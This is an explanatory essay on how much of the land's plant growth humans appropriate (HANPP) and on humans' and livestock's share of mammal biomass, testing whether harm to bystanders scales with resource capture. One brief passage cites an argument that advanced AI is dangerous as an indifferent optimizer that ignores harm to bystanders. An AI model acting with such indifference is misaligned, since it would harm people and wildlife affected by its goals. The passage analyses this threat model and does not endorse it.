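# Human appropriation of plant growth, and whether harm to bystanders scales with resource use

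## What does it mean to say that harm scales with resource use?

*Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production* (Haberl, Erb and Krausmann, 2014) reports an estimate that humans harvested, burned or prevented about a quarter of the plant growth that the world's land could have produced in 2005. Humans, their livestock and their pets make up about 95% of the mass of all living mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

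People often cite the two figures as evidence for the general claim that a powerful agent harms others in proportion to the resources it takes, whatever it intends. By this reasoning, humans reduced the world's wild mammal populations without setting out to, because they wanted food, timber and space. Some arguments about advanced AI rely on the same pattern. But the claim combines several statements, and some of them could be true while others are false.

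### Stocks, flows and capture

Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into energy-rich compounds, and they burn some of these compounds to stay alive. The rest, called net primary production (NPP), becomes new leaves, roots, wood and seeds. Nearly every animal, fungus and microbe lives on it, directly or indirectly. NASA's *HANPP Collection* treats NPP as the primary source of food energy for the world's ecosystems.

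The "quarter" in the opening figure refers to the human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP. Haberl and colleagues define it as potential NPP, meaning the growth that natural vegetation would achieve under the present climate if nobody used the land, minus the growth that remains in the ecosystem after harvest. Suppose a hectare would grow 10 tonnes a year as forest but grows 8 as wheat, and the harvest removes or kills 5 of those. Three tonnes remain in the ecosystem, so HANPP is 7 tonnes. Of these, 2 were lost by growing wheat instead of forest, and 5 were removed or killed by the harvest. The 10 tonnes is a model estimate because the forest isn't there to measure.

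Biomass is the total mass of living things in a group at one moment, roughly the number of animals times their average weight. Forty sheep of 50 kilograms come to two tonnes. Biomass is therefore a stock, whereas NPP is a flow, the amount of new plant growth over a period such as a year. When farmers replace a forest with cropland, a large stock of carbon disappears, yet the new crops may grow as much each year as the trees did, or more. For this reason Haberl and colleagues call HANPP and human effects on biomass stocks "far from perfectly correlated". The quarter and the 95% are also different kinds of measurement, so neither can be inferred from the other. In addition, the 95% is a share, which can rise because farmers raise more cattle, without any wild mammals dying.

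Throughput is the yearly flow of energy and materials that an agent takes in, uses and discharges. For a household, this is the groceries, water and electricity that come in and the rubbish, sewage and heat that go out. Capture is the part of a shared resource that an agent makes unavailable to others, whether or not the agent uses it. A hotel guest who leaves a towel on a deckchair and goes back to bed has captured the chair without using it. Farming and forestry also capture a good deal without using it. About a third of what HANPP counts as harvest is material such as stubble, dead roots and burnt vegetation, which never enters the economy. A bystander is a being that an agent's activity affects, though it is neither the target of that activity nor a party to it, such as a neighbour downwind of a bonfire.

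### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that harm and capture are positively correlated. Places or periods in which capture rose a lot while wildlife held steady would count against it, as would severe losses under very light capture. People usually add that harm rises "in proportion" to capture, which is easier to refute because it requires harm to double when capture doubles.

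The causal version holds that more capture causes more harm. The ecologist Peter Vitousek and his co-authors held an early form of it in 1986, writing in a passage quoted by Haberl and colleagues that other species "must use the leftovers" of human consumption, and that the human take of plant growth clearly contributes to extinctions. A correlation between capture and harm would not establish that one causes the other. A new road may bring both farmers and hunters into a forest, and if the hunters do most of the killing, animals will be missing where there is cropland even though farming did little of the damage. Evidence would count against the causal version if the correlation disappeared once researchers controlled for hunting and pollution, or if animal populations did not respond when capture changed and other pressures stayed constant. As of 2014, Haberl and colleagues thought it was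 not yet possible to test directly whether HANPP causes species loss by reducing the food supply.

The boldest version of the claim is that, at equal capture, an agent's intentions make no difference to the harm. Suppose two estates clear the same area and take the same harvest, but one owner delays mowing until the ground-nesting birds have fledged. If more birds survive on that estate, the owner's intentions made a difference. An owner who farms less land out of concern for birds is not a counterexample, because capture has changed too. But that owner does count against the phrase "whatever it intends" as people ordinarily use it, since it implies that good intentions do not change capture either.

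All of this requires a measure of harm that is separate from the measure of capture. If we count a high HANPP value as the harm itself, the claim becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about animals. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) maps the two separately, using HANPP for every year since 1600 and a metric of ecological disruption called EcoRisk.

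People also disagree about what counts as harm. Most of the wildlife literature counts lost animals, populations and species. The website Reducing Suffering looks at the same data out of concern for the suffering of wild animals, and uses NPP as a rough guide to how much morally relevant brain activity an ecosystem produces. Somebody who thinks that most wild lives contain more misery than pleasure could count a fall in animal numbers as a benefit. That dispute is about the value of the loss. How closely the loss tracks capture is a separate question, and the usual measure, animals and species lost, is enough to answer it.

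### An accounting frame, and its limits

It helps to break the path from resource use to harm into factors:

harm = throughput × overlap × damage per unit

Overlap is the share of throughput that the agent draws from resources bystanders need. Throughput multiplied by overlap gives capture, as long as the count also includes growth that the agent destroys or prevents, as HANPP does. Damage per unit is the loss to bystanders for each unit of shared resource captured.

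A bottling plant that uses 1,000 cubic metres of water a day, a fifth of it from the spring that supplies a village, captures 200 cubic metres a day. In a wet April the villagers may not notice, but in August the same capture may leave them with dry taps. If the plant doubles its output and takes all the extra water from the sea, throughput doubles, overlap falls from 20% to 10%, and capture stays at 200. For small changes, the percentage growth in harm is roughly the sum of the percentage growth in throughput, overlap and damage per unit, so harm grows in proportion to throughput only where overlap and damage per unit stay constant or their changes cancel out. The version about intentions already holds capture fixed, so it amounts to the claim that an agent's aims do not affect damage per unit.

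Environmental scientists use a similar formula, IPAT, in which impact = population × affluence × technology. Meadows (1995) described the three factors as the number of people, the amount of stuff each person uses, and the pollution or waste behind each piece of stuff, which is greater for a car than for a bicycle.

The formula is usually traced to a 1971 paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren. That paper, republished by MAHB, a network hosted at Stanford, contains a looser relation, I = P × F(P), where F is impact per person and depends on population size. *A brief history of “IPAT”* (Holdren, 2018) recounts that the three-factor form first appeared in a critique that he and Ehrlich circulated late in 1971 and published the following spring. They were answering the biologist Barry Commoner, who had written pollution as population × production per person × pollution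 per unit of production, and who blamed the last factor, faulty technology, for 95% of the problem. Ehrlich and Holdren replied that all three factors matter and that they affect one another.

The formula could not settle the quarrel. In practice, the technology term is usually whatever remains after dividing impact by the other two terms, so the equation balances for any data. The sociologists behind a statistical alternative called STIRPAT objected in a newsletter of the American Sociological Association (2004) that an accounting equation that must balance by definition is a poor tool for testing hypotheses, and that it assumes impact is strictly proportional to each factor. Even so, Chertow (2000) notes in *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants* that people once used it to determine which single variable did the most damage.

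Figures in the 1971 paper show how easily that exercise gives different answers. Between 1940 and 1969, the population of the United States grew by 53% and its total energy use by 140%. On what they call the simplest assumption, Ehrlich and Holdren attribute 38% of the energy increase (53 divided by 140) to population. But energy use per person must also have grown by about 57%, and the two kinds of growth multiply. Of the 140 percentage points, 53 come from population alone, 57 from use per person alone and 30 from the combination. If those 30 are also assigned to population, its share becomes 59%. For electricity alone, which grew by 760%, the simplest assumption gives population a 7% share. All three answers are arithmetically correct. Dividing harm into throughput, overlap and damage per unit has the same weakness, because anyone who calculates the last factor as a remainder can make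 the product come out right without explaining anything. The division is useful for sorting evidence about each factor, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The factors also vary. In the text that MAHB republished, Ehrlich and Holdren imagine a lake that can break down the raw sewage of 500 people but that 505 people may overload. The first 500 do almost no damage per person and the last five ruin the lake, so the average harm from past use may be a bad guide to the harm from the next unit. They also describe slower changes. Impact per person rises as miners exhaust rich ores and turn to poorer ones, and as fishing crews on depleted grounds spend more energy on each catch. They allow that more benign technologies can sometimes reduce it.

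### Three routes to harm

An agent's resource use can harm others in several ways. The victim may be the resource, as with a hunted deer or a netted cod. It may lose something it lives on, as when a meadow becomes a wheat field. Or it may suffer from the agent's waste. A population can be harmed in more than one of these ways at once. When the world's fish catch fell in 1969, Ehrlich and Holdren blamed overfishing by rich countries and, as a likely further cause, pollution from farmland runoff.

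Each route depends mainly on a different factor. Hunting can do enormous damage with a tiny throughput, because every unit taken is an animal. Habitat loss depends heavily on overlap, meaning whether the agent wants the same land and plants as its neighbours. Wastes damage a shared resource, clean air or water, and the damage depends on where they are discharged and how much that place can absorb.

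The headline HANPP figure mainly reflects the second path. Haberl and colleagues contrast HANPP with the ecological footprint, which tries to cover resource supply, waste absorption and the space occupied by buildings and roads. HANPP covers only biomass and built-up land, so it excludes carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations. Even on farmland, it captures damage only where people reduce plant growth. A pesticide that kills insects and raises yields can lower HANPP.

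Hunting also complicates the word "bystander". A hunter targets an individual deer but may not want the species to disappear. If enough hunters each kill one, the species can disappear without anyone intending it. The wolves that depend on the deer for food are bystanders either way.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

A gardener who scatters slug poison intends to kill slugs. If she knows that it will also kill some of the hedgehogs that eat the slugs, she foresees that harm without intending it. If she doesn't know about the risk to hedgehogs, she neither foresees nor intends the harm. Moral philosophers have long argued over how much the difference between intending and foreseeing harm matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* states the principle that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where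 causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the standard example, a terror bomber who aims at civilian deaths to weaken the enemy is supposed to differ morally from a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that people next door will die.

The line is not always clear. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the observation that some acts the principle seems to condemn are arguably not intentional harming, since the agent intends neither the harm nor anything very close to it. For example, a hunter could sincerely say that he wanted the meat and that the animal's death was incidental.

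The principle governs what an agent may do and has no bearing on how many civilians or hedgehogs die. A person can therefore accept it in full and still believe that intentions make no difference to the outcome when the amount of resources captured is the same.

The version about intentions is worth considering only for agents that are not trying to hurt anyone, because a malicious agent will look for ways to do harm that take few resources, such as poisoning a well. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on superintelligent AI, also attributes the danger of AI to agents without malice: "The issue is not malice, but indifference". An indifferent optimizer pursues its goal effectively and gives no weight to what happens to bystanders. It has no reason to do extra damage, or to give up any part of its goal to avoid damage. Foresight alone will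 not change its conduct, since it can predict the harm and carry on. A farmer who would gladly have mown a week later, but never learned that there were nests in the grass, destroys as many nests as an indifferent one.

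## How much of the land's plant growth do humans take?

Humans take roughly a fifth to a quarter of the plant growth that the world's land could produce, under the definition that recent global studies share. Other definitions give figures from 3% to 39%. Any test of whether harm rises with how much humans take depends on what the chosen figure includes.

### How the account works

HANPP is the sum of harvest and lost productivity:

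HANPP = harvest + (potential NPP − actual NPP)

Harvest includes everything that people cut, burn, feed to grazing animals or kill while harvesting. Lost productivity is potential NPP minus actual NPP (the growth of the vegetation now on the land). The growth left in the ecosystem is actual NPP minus harvest, so harvest plus lost productivity equals potential NPP minus the growth left.

In an illustrative field, natural vegetation would grow 600 grams of carbon per square metre a year. The field grows 450 under crops, and the harvest removes or kills 320. Lost productivity is 150, so HANPP is 320 + 150 = 470, or 78% of potential. The remaining 130 grams of growth stay in the ecosystem, and subtracting them from the potential 600 also gives 470.

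Suppose the farmer then switches to better seed and more fertilizer. Growth rises to 600 and the harvest to 450. Lost productivity is now zero, so HANPP is 450, or 75% of potential. The harvest has risen by 41%, HANPP has fallen by 4%, and the growth left for other species has risen from 130 to 150.

HANPP can be negative. If a patch of desert would naturally grow 100 grams, but an irrigated crop there grows 500 and the harvest takes 350, then 150 grams remain and HANPP is −50. In their 2014 review, Haberl and colleagues report negative values only over small areas, mainly on irrigated dry land.

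*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that plant growth above the natural level generally indicates heavy use of irrigation, fertilizer or pesticides, all of which harm biodiversity. In the harm formula, such farming may reduce capture and raise damage per unit.

HANPP is also somewhat too high as a measure of capture wherever people leave a lot of straw or branches behind. Straw that a farmer leaves on the field counts as harvest, although fungi and worms will eat it. Haberl and colleagues think it right to include such material when studying pressure on biodiversity, but they accept that a study of the land's carbon balance might leave it out.

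### What the quarter consists of

The best-known estimate comes from Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*. They put HANPP in 2000 at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon, or 23.8% of potential NPP. Harvest accounted for 53% of HANPP, lost productivity for 40%, and human-caused fires for 7%.

People eat very little of this directly as plants. Two-thirds of the harvest, counting plants burned in fires, entered the economy in 2000. The 2014 review classes about 60% of that portion as animal feed, 16% as wood and 14% as plant food for humans. By these shares, the plants people ate contained about 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon, or 1.3% of potential NPP, and animal feed contained about 3.7 billion tonnes, or nearly 6%.

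Lost productivity has several causes. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, explain that most cropland produces less plant growth than the vegetation it replaced because crops have a short growing season, and because one or two species use sunlight and other resources less fully than a mix of native ones. Buildings and roads prevent almost all growth, but they occupy little land. Soil degradation has a larger effect. Haberl and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's annual land NPP is about 2% lower because of degraded drylands.

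Cropland covered 12% of the ice-free land in 2000 and accounted for about half of global HANPP. On average, people took 19% of potential growth on grazing land and 7% in managed forests. For 2020, Matej and colleagues estimated HANPP at 36% of potential growth in Europe, 30% in Asia, 20% in Africa, and 13% or 14% in the Americas and in Russia and Central Asia.

These regional figures assign HANPP to the land where the plants grew, so a Dutch pig farmer who buys Brazilian soya adds to HANPP in Brazil. To trace these links, researchers calculate "embodied HANPP", the plant growth taken at every stage of producing what a country's people consume. The 2014 review reports that about 1.7 billion tonnes of it a year crossed borders through trade, mostly from thinly populated regions to crowded ones.

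### Why the estimates run from 3% to 39%

In 1973 the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens made the first estimate. They put the plant material that people used directly at about 3% of the growth of all land plants.

Vitousek, Ehrlich and colleagues (1986) made three estimates. The low estimate, about 3%, included only what people and livestock consumed. The intermediate estimate, 27%, added everything that grew on land used for human purposes, such as cropland and tree plantations, as well as land clearing, fires and logging waste. The high estimate, 39%, also included growth lost through land conversion and degradation, and is the source of the often-repeated claim that humans take 40% of the planet's plant growth.

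The illustrative field shows how much the result can change with the definition, even when the measurements stay the same. Suppose that of the 320 grams harvested there, people and livestock use 200 and the rest is straw and dead roots. The low definition counts only the 200 grams used, or 33% of potential. The intermediate one counts all 450 grams that grow in the field (75%), and the high one adds the 150 that no longer grow, for a total of 600 (100%). HANPP as Haberl and colleagues define it is 470 grams, or 78%, because it leaves out the 130 grams that stay in the ecosystem.

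Wright (1990), who wanted an indicator of pressure on wildlife, estimated human appropriation by subtracting the growth left in ecosystems from potential growth, as later studies do, but excluded wood harvest and fires. Rojstaczer, Sterling and Moore (2001) used Vitousek's intermediate definition and tried to work out how uncertain the resulting estimate was. Their central figure was 32%, with a range from 10% to 55%.

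Haberl and colleagues object that this enormous range came from using global average factors when detailed maps and statistics already existed. They had a rival estimate to defend, but they tested the earlier figures well. They recalculated human appropriation under Vitousek's three definitions, using a much richer database for the year 2000, and the results confirmed the original estimates. They conclude that published figures differ because of their definitions rather than poor data.

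Marc Imhoff and colleagues (2004) started with national figures for the consumption of food, timber and other plant products, then scaled them up to include waste such as crop residues and wood lost in felling. Scientific American reported that they compared the result with average plant growth between 1982 and 1998, which is actual rather than potential NPP. They estimated that humans take 20%, with a range of 14% to 26%. They also mapped this use by where the products were consumed, and found that people in large cities consume 300 times as much plant growth as the land there produces.

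Amounts in the table below are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. Each denominator marked "about" is the amount taken divided by the published share.

| Estimate and period | What counts as taken | Denominator | Amount taken | Share (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittaker and Likens, 1950s | Direct use | Potential NPP, 54 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Vitousek and colleagues, low, 1970s | Direct use by people and livestock | Potential NPP, 75 | 2.6 | 3% |
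| Vitousek and colleagues, intermediate, 1970s | Direct use, all growth on human-dominated land, clearing, fires, logging waste | Potential NPP, 75 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Vitousek and colleagues, high, 1970s | The intermediate items plus lost productivity | Potential NPP, 75 | 29.5 | 39% |
| Wright, 1970s–1980s | Potential NPP minus growth left, without wood harvest and fires | Potential NPP, about 74 | 17.7 | 24% (20–30%) |
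| Rojstaczer and co-authors, 1980s–1990s | As in Vitousek's intermediate estimate | Land NPP, about 61 | 19.5 ± 14 | 32% (10–55%) |
| Imhoff and colleagues, 1995 | Growth needed to supply what people consume | Actual NPP, about 57 | 11.5 (8.0–14.8) | 20% (14–26%) |
| Haberl and colleagues, 2000 | Harvest, fires and lost productivity | Potential NPP, 66 | 15.6 | 24% |
| Krausmann and colleagues, 2005 | Harvest, fires and lost productivity | Potential NPP, about 59 | 14.8 | 25% |
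| Matej and colleagues, 2020 | Harvest and lost productivity, no separate item for fires | Potential NPP, 62 | 11.7 | 19% |

Fire is hard to account for under any definition. People burn grassland and clear forest with fire, but they also put out fires started by lightning, so it isn't obvious how much more burns because of them. Estimates differ even for the same year, with human-caused fires making up 7% of HANPP in the 2007 study and about 12% in the 2014 review.

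### A quarter or a fifth?

The last two rows of the table use nearly the same definition and come from overlapping groups of researchers, yet one gives 25% and the other 19%. The components of the two estimates give reason for caution about reading this difference as a fall in human appropriation between 2005 and 2020.

Krausmann and colleagues put harvest at 70% of total HANPP in 2005, or about 10.4 billion tonnes. Matej and colleagues put it at 10.3 billion tonnes in 2020. The two studies' HANPP totals differ almost entirely because of lost productivity, which was about 4.4 billion tonnes in the 2005 estimate and 1.4 billion in the 2020 estimate. Most of that gap is on cropland. Krausmann and colleagues calculated that the world's cropland grew 1.6 billion tonnes less in 2005 than natural vegetation would have, while Matej and colleagues calculated that it grew 0.9 billion tonnes more in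 2020, mainly because of very high figures for Asia.

Crop yields rose over those fifteen years, which would shrink the loss. But the newer study also uses a different vegetation model for potential NPP, a new land-use map and a lower estimate of what cattle eat, so comparing the two totals can't show how much of the change was real and how much came from the new methods. Matej and colleagues report that their totals agree with the closest earlier study, a 2022 global reconstruction by Thomas Kastner and co-authors. That agreement is reassuring, but it is not an independent check, because they adapted their methods from that study.

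Different definitions explain the spread in published estimates from 3% to 39%, but not the smaller gap between 19% and 25%. "About a quarter" is still a fair description of the published figure for 2005, but "a fifth to a quarter" would be safer for the present.

Recent assessments of planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits for human pressure on the Earth, report a higher share, roughly 30%. They use pre-industrial plant growth as the denominator. Potential NPP is instead based on today's climate and air, and the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air makes plants grow faster. Krausmann and colleagues include this fertilizing effect in their standard estimate, and they tested its influence by also running a version that held potential NPP at its 1990 level. A pre-industrial baseline removes the effect altogether, which makes the denominator smaller and the share larger.

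But the choice of baseline can't explain the whole difference. For 11.7 billion tonnes to be 30%, the baseline would have to be 39 billion tonnes, far below every estimate of land NPP in the table. The planetary-boundary assessments must also count more growth as taken.

The choice of baseline also determines whether the extra plant growth caused by human emissions offsets what people take. It doesn't when the baseline is potential NPP, because the added carbon dioxide raises potential and actual growth alike. HANPP therefore measures the effect of land use, and untouched forest has a HANPP of zero no matter how much faster its trees now grow.

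### What researchers measure and what they model

The figures for crops and timber are the most reliable. Governments report them to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that compiles world farming statistics. Data on land cover come from satellite maps. The makers of the maps used in the 2025 study claim they are over 70% accurate overall and about 90% accurate for cropland.

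Official statistics cover the grain but not the straw and roots, so researchers estimate those from the reported harvest using standard ratios, such as the ratio of grain to the whole plant above ground. They then add an allowance for growth lost before harvest, such as leaves that insects ate. On cropland, this allowance is essentially all the growth they count as left for other species.

Grazing is harder to estimate because hardly any country records how much grass its animals eat. Researchers calculate how much feed the livestock need, subtract the feed crops and crop residues they receive, and assume that the animals grazed the rest. The result depends heavily on how much feed each animal is assumed to need. Earlier studies estimated this from both milk yields and carcass weights and used the higher figure; Matej and colleagues used the lower. In a few countries, the calculated demand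 still exceeded all the grass that the model could supply. For extreme cases such as India, they raised the growth available for grazing to as much as three times the modelled level. In other countries where supply still fell short, they cut the estimated grazing. These choices matter because grazing land accounts for close to 30% of HANPP in both the 2013 and 2025 studies.

Some components are assumptions. Both studies assume that managed forest grows as much as natural forest would, so they count no lost productivity there. Krausmann and colleagues assume the same for natural grassland that has not degraded, and a 20% loss where pasture has replaced forest. They explain that reliable data are lacking and that case studies contradict one another. The 2025 study assumes that paving and building remove two-thirds of potential growth on built-up land, and that mowing and pruning take another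 sixth.

Potential NPP comes entirely from models. Ecologists can measure the growth of existing vegetation by cutting and weighing plants from sample plots through the season. A report by the IPCC's *Working Group I*, the physical-science group of the United Nations climate panel, used such field measurements to estimate global land NPP at about 60 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Satellite and atmospheric data gave similar values, though every method had large uncertainties. But researchers can in theory check a model of potential NPP only in places without human influence, as Matej and colleagues acknowledge.

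Vegetation models simulate photosynthesis, plant respiration and competition between plants under a given climate. Most of the models that Matej and colleagues compare give about 60 billion tonnes of plant growth for the year 2000, but one gives 78 billion.

An error in potential NPP shifts HANPP's share of potential growth in opposite directions on cropland and in managed forests. In the illustrative field, actual growth and harvest come from crop statistics, so they stay the same when the model changes. If potential growth there is 700 grams instead of 600, HANPP rises from 470 to 570 grams and from 78% to 81% of potential. In a managed forest where loggers remove 50 grams a year, the account sets actual growth equal to potential growth, so HANPP stays at 50 grams and its share falls from 8% to 7%. These errors partly offset each other in the global percentage but not in the global tonnage,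 because each gram added to potential NPP on cropland adds a gram to HANPP, while the forest figure doesn't change.

Haberl and colleagues similarly regard the absolute amount of HANPP as uncertain, but they find that its trend over the last century looks much the same under quite different assumptions.

### Plant growth as a flow of power

NPP is a flow of energy as well as carbon, so it can be expressed in watts. Dry plant matter contains about 18.5 kilojoules per gram and is roughly half carbon, which gives 37 kilojoules per gram of carbon. The figures that follow are calculated from that value.

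The 2013 study implies a potential NPP of about 59 billion tonnes of carbon a year. At 37 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is about 70 terawatts (trillion watts). It would be 92 terawatts with the outlying model's 78 billion tonnes. Humans appropriated about 17 terawatts in 2005, and the 2025 study's figure for 2020 is equivalent to about 14.

In 2005, humans appropriated plant growth containing 2.3 tonnes of carbon per person, equivalent to a steady 2,700 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts. The other 2,600 watts include wood, straw, the feed that livestock metabolize, vegetation burned in fires, and the growth that land use prevented.

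### Land and sea

All of these figures refer to land, because HANPP research has dealt almost entirely with land ecosystems. For fisheries, Daniel Pauly and Villy Christensen estimated in 1995 that the world's catch required about 8% of the plant growth, mostly algae, in seas and fresh waters. They traced the catch back through the food chain to the algae that had fed it, so a tonne of tuna counts for far more algae than a tonne of sardines. The 8% is the growth that went into producing the catch, whereas HANPP on land is the growth missing from the ecosystem, so the two percentages can't be added or averaged.

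## How much of the world's mammal mass is humans and their livestock?

The world's mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Humans account for 36% of this, livestock and pets for 59%, and wild mammals for 5% (about 2% on land and 3% in the sea). Humans and their animals make up 98% of the mammal mass on land.

These shares are fairly well established, but the past weight of wild mammals is much less certain, and it matters more for judging whether human growth harmed other animals.

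### How researchers arrive at 95%

In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimate that people weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and livestock about 630 million. Cattle alone weigh 420 million tonnes, more than all the people. According to Our World in Data, they calculated the figure for people by multiplying the 2021 population of 7.95 billion by an average of 50 kilograms, which is low for an adult but allows for children. For livestock, they multiplied the FAO's animal counts by typical weights in each region.

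Dogs add about 20 million tonnes, roughly as much as all wild land mammals. The estimate for dogs assumes nearly a billion of them, including strays, at 22 kilograms each. Our World in Data considers this estimate somewhat high.

Nobody has counted most wild mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues found worldwide population figures for 392 land species, about 6% of the total, mostly in the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of extinction risk. Many of these species are large, and together they weigh 12 million tonnes. To estimate the mass of another 4,413 species, the researchers calculated how many animals per square kilometre each of the 392 counted species has across its range. They then fitted a statistical model to predict this density from body mass, range size, diet, extinction risk and mammal group. They multiplied the predicted density of each uncounted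 species by the area of suitable habitat in its range and by its average weight. This added 10 million tonnes, for a total of about 22 million on land.

When the researchers tested the model on species with known populations, its predictions were typically off by a factor of five or six, or about ten in the version used for animals under a kilogram. These errors don't simply cancel when the predictions are added up. Suppose the model predicts 100 tonnes for each of two species, and one prediction is ten times too high while the other is ten times too low. The true total is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 tonnes, not 200. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied each prediction by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the typical error on a logarithmic scale. This multiplier is about 4 for larger species and about 14 for small ones. Much of the modelled 10 million tonnes therefore depends on how well the correction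 fits the model's errors.

Counts are better for marine mammals than for land mammals. Worldwide figures exist for 72 of the 121 marine species in the census, and the total mass is about 39 million tonnes, three-fifths of it baleen whales.

The published ranges for wild mammal mass are 13 to 38 million tonnes on land and 20 to 80 million at sea. Wild mammals would make up about 10% of all mammal mass if both totals were at the top of their range, and 3% if both were at the bottom.

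Luca Santini and two co-authors argued that the land total is too low. They multiplied population densities measured at particular sites by the size of each species' range, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer that about 85% of this mass belongs to ten large, closely monitored species. They add that the method gives Australia 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person, and ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts accept. Researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so a density measured at a study site is usually too high for the whole range.

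That is a good answer for kangaroos and wildebeest, though it can't confirm the modelled figures for small animals that nobody has counted. But the dispute hardly changes the overall proportions. Even if wild mammals on land weighed 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up only about 8% of total mammal mass, plus the share of the remaining species.

An earlier census gives nearly the same split. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, measured biomass by its carbon content, which is about a sixth of an animal's live weight. They found 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon in humans, 0.1 billion in livestock and 0.007 billion in wild mammals, so the wild share is about 4%. Bar-On and Milo also worked on the 2023 census, so the two studies are not independent. *Circling the drain* cites very different totals, which it summarizes as 1,850 million tonnes of vertebrates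 in 2015, excluding seals, birds and amphibians. The figure for people is close to Greenspoon's, but the one for domesticated animals is more than twice as large. Even so, wildlife makes up 1% of the total, compared with 2% for wild land mammals in the 2023 census.

Humans and livestock make up a much smaller share of all animal mass than of mammal mass. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all animals contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, half of it in arthropods such as insects and crustaceans, and about a third in fish. Termites alone weigh nearly as much as people. Humans and livestock account for roughly 8% of the animal total, though that total could be wrong by a factor of five.

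### Gains and losses since 1850

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The table gives the study's estimates for 1850 and today, with land and sea shown separately. The land figures are from Our World in Data, and the sea figures are from *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a Weizmann Institute of Science press release on the study. Today's land figure comes from the 2023 census.

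| Group | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals on land | about 50 | about 20 | down about 60% |
| Wild mammals at sea | about 130 | about 40 | down about 70% |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 | up 5.5-fold |
| All mammals | about 400 | about 1,160 | up nearly threefold |

The 1850 figures for wild land and sea mammals add up to 180 million tonnes, which the study rounds to 200 million. The press release reports that wild mammal mass fell by about 70%, from 200 million to 60 million tonnes, while the paper's abstract says only that it more than halved.

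The press release also says that human biomass rose by "roughly 700 percent" and that of domesticated animals by 400%. The 700% could mean that humans together now weigh either seven or eight times as much as in 1850. Given today's weights, the two groups would have totaled about 220 million tonnes in 1850 if they grew sevenfold and fourfold, or about 180 million if they grew eightfold and fivefold. Both totals round to 200 million, so the combined 5.5-fold rise is the safer figure.

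The mass of land mammals has quadrupled since 1850, from about 250 million tonnes to well over 1,000 million. Our World in Data describes total mammal mass as having quadrupled too, but the rise is closer to threefold when sea mammals are included, because whales and seals made up a third of all mammal mass in 1850.

Since 1850, humans and domesticated mammals have gained about 900 million tonnes, while wild land mammals have lost about 30 million. These figures don't fit a fixed food supply in which each extra tonne of cattle means a tonne less of deer or antelope. Most of the wild mammal mass lost was at sea, where the cause was whaling rather than competition with livestock.

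The supply available to mammals must therefore have grown. Our World in Data attributes this to fertilizer, fossil fuels, faster-growing crops and the clearing of land for livestock. A rough calculation suggests another reason, which is that wild mammals ate only a small share of what plants could produce. Based on the shares in the 2014 review by Haberl and colleagues, animal feed contained about 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000. Livestock bodies contain about 0.1 billion tonnes, so farm animals eat some 35 times their own carbon every year. If the wild land mammals of 1850 ate at the same rate, they ate about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, or half a percent of the land's potential plant growth. Small animals eat more for their weight, but even at three times the rate the share would be under 2%.

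Insects, fungi and microbes consumed most of the remaining plant growth. Livestock could multiply largely by eating plants that would otherwise have fed these organisms, so comparing only mammals may miss most of the creatures that lost food.

None of this clears farming of blame for the losses on land. If a fence cuts a herd of wild horses off from its pasture, a rise in the world's total supply of fodder doesn't help that herd.

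### How many wild mammals were there before?

People had been hunting and farming for thousands of years by 1850, so a comparison that starts then leaves out earlier losses. Lior Greenspoon, quoted by Caltech, says historical baselines guard against a gradual change in what people accept as normal in nature. But the further back a baseline goes, the less anyone knows about it.

The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky made a serious case for a fixed supply in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008). He argued that plant growth limits the combined mass of large animals, so more humans must mean a smaller mass of other large animals. He studied the megafauna, animals of at least 44 kilograms. About half of these species died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. He estimated how many of each species there had been from the population densities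 of living animals of similar size, and assumed that each species occupied 7% to 9% of its continent.

In Barnosky's results, the growing mass of humans at first matched the loss of other large animals. Then, between about 15,000 and 11,500 years ago, the combined mass fell sharply because the loss of those animals far exceeded the growth in humans. He concluded that more than a simple trade-off was involved, and proposed a mixture of hunting, habitat change and climate. The combined mass took about 9,700 years to return to its old level, near the start of the Industrial Revolution, and then rose far above it as people began to burn fossil fuels.

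The slow recovery suggests a limit that only fossil energy could raise, though its timing depends on an assumption about livestock. Barnosky assumed that early farmers had as many animals per person as people have today, which he acknowledges is too many. With fewer animals, the recovery would have come later. He describes the whole calculation as good only to an order of magnitude.

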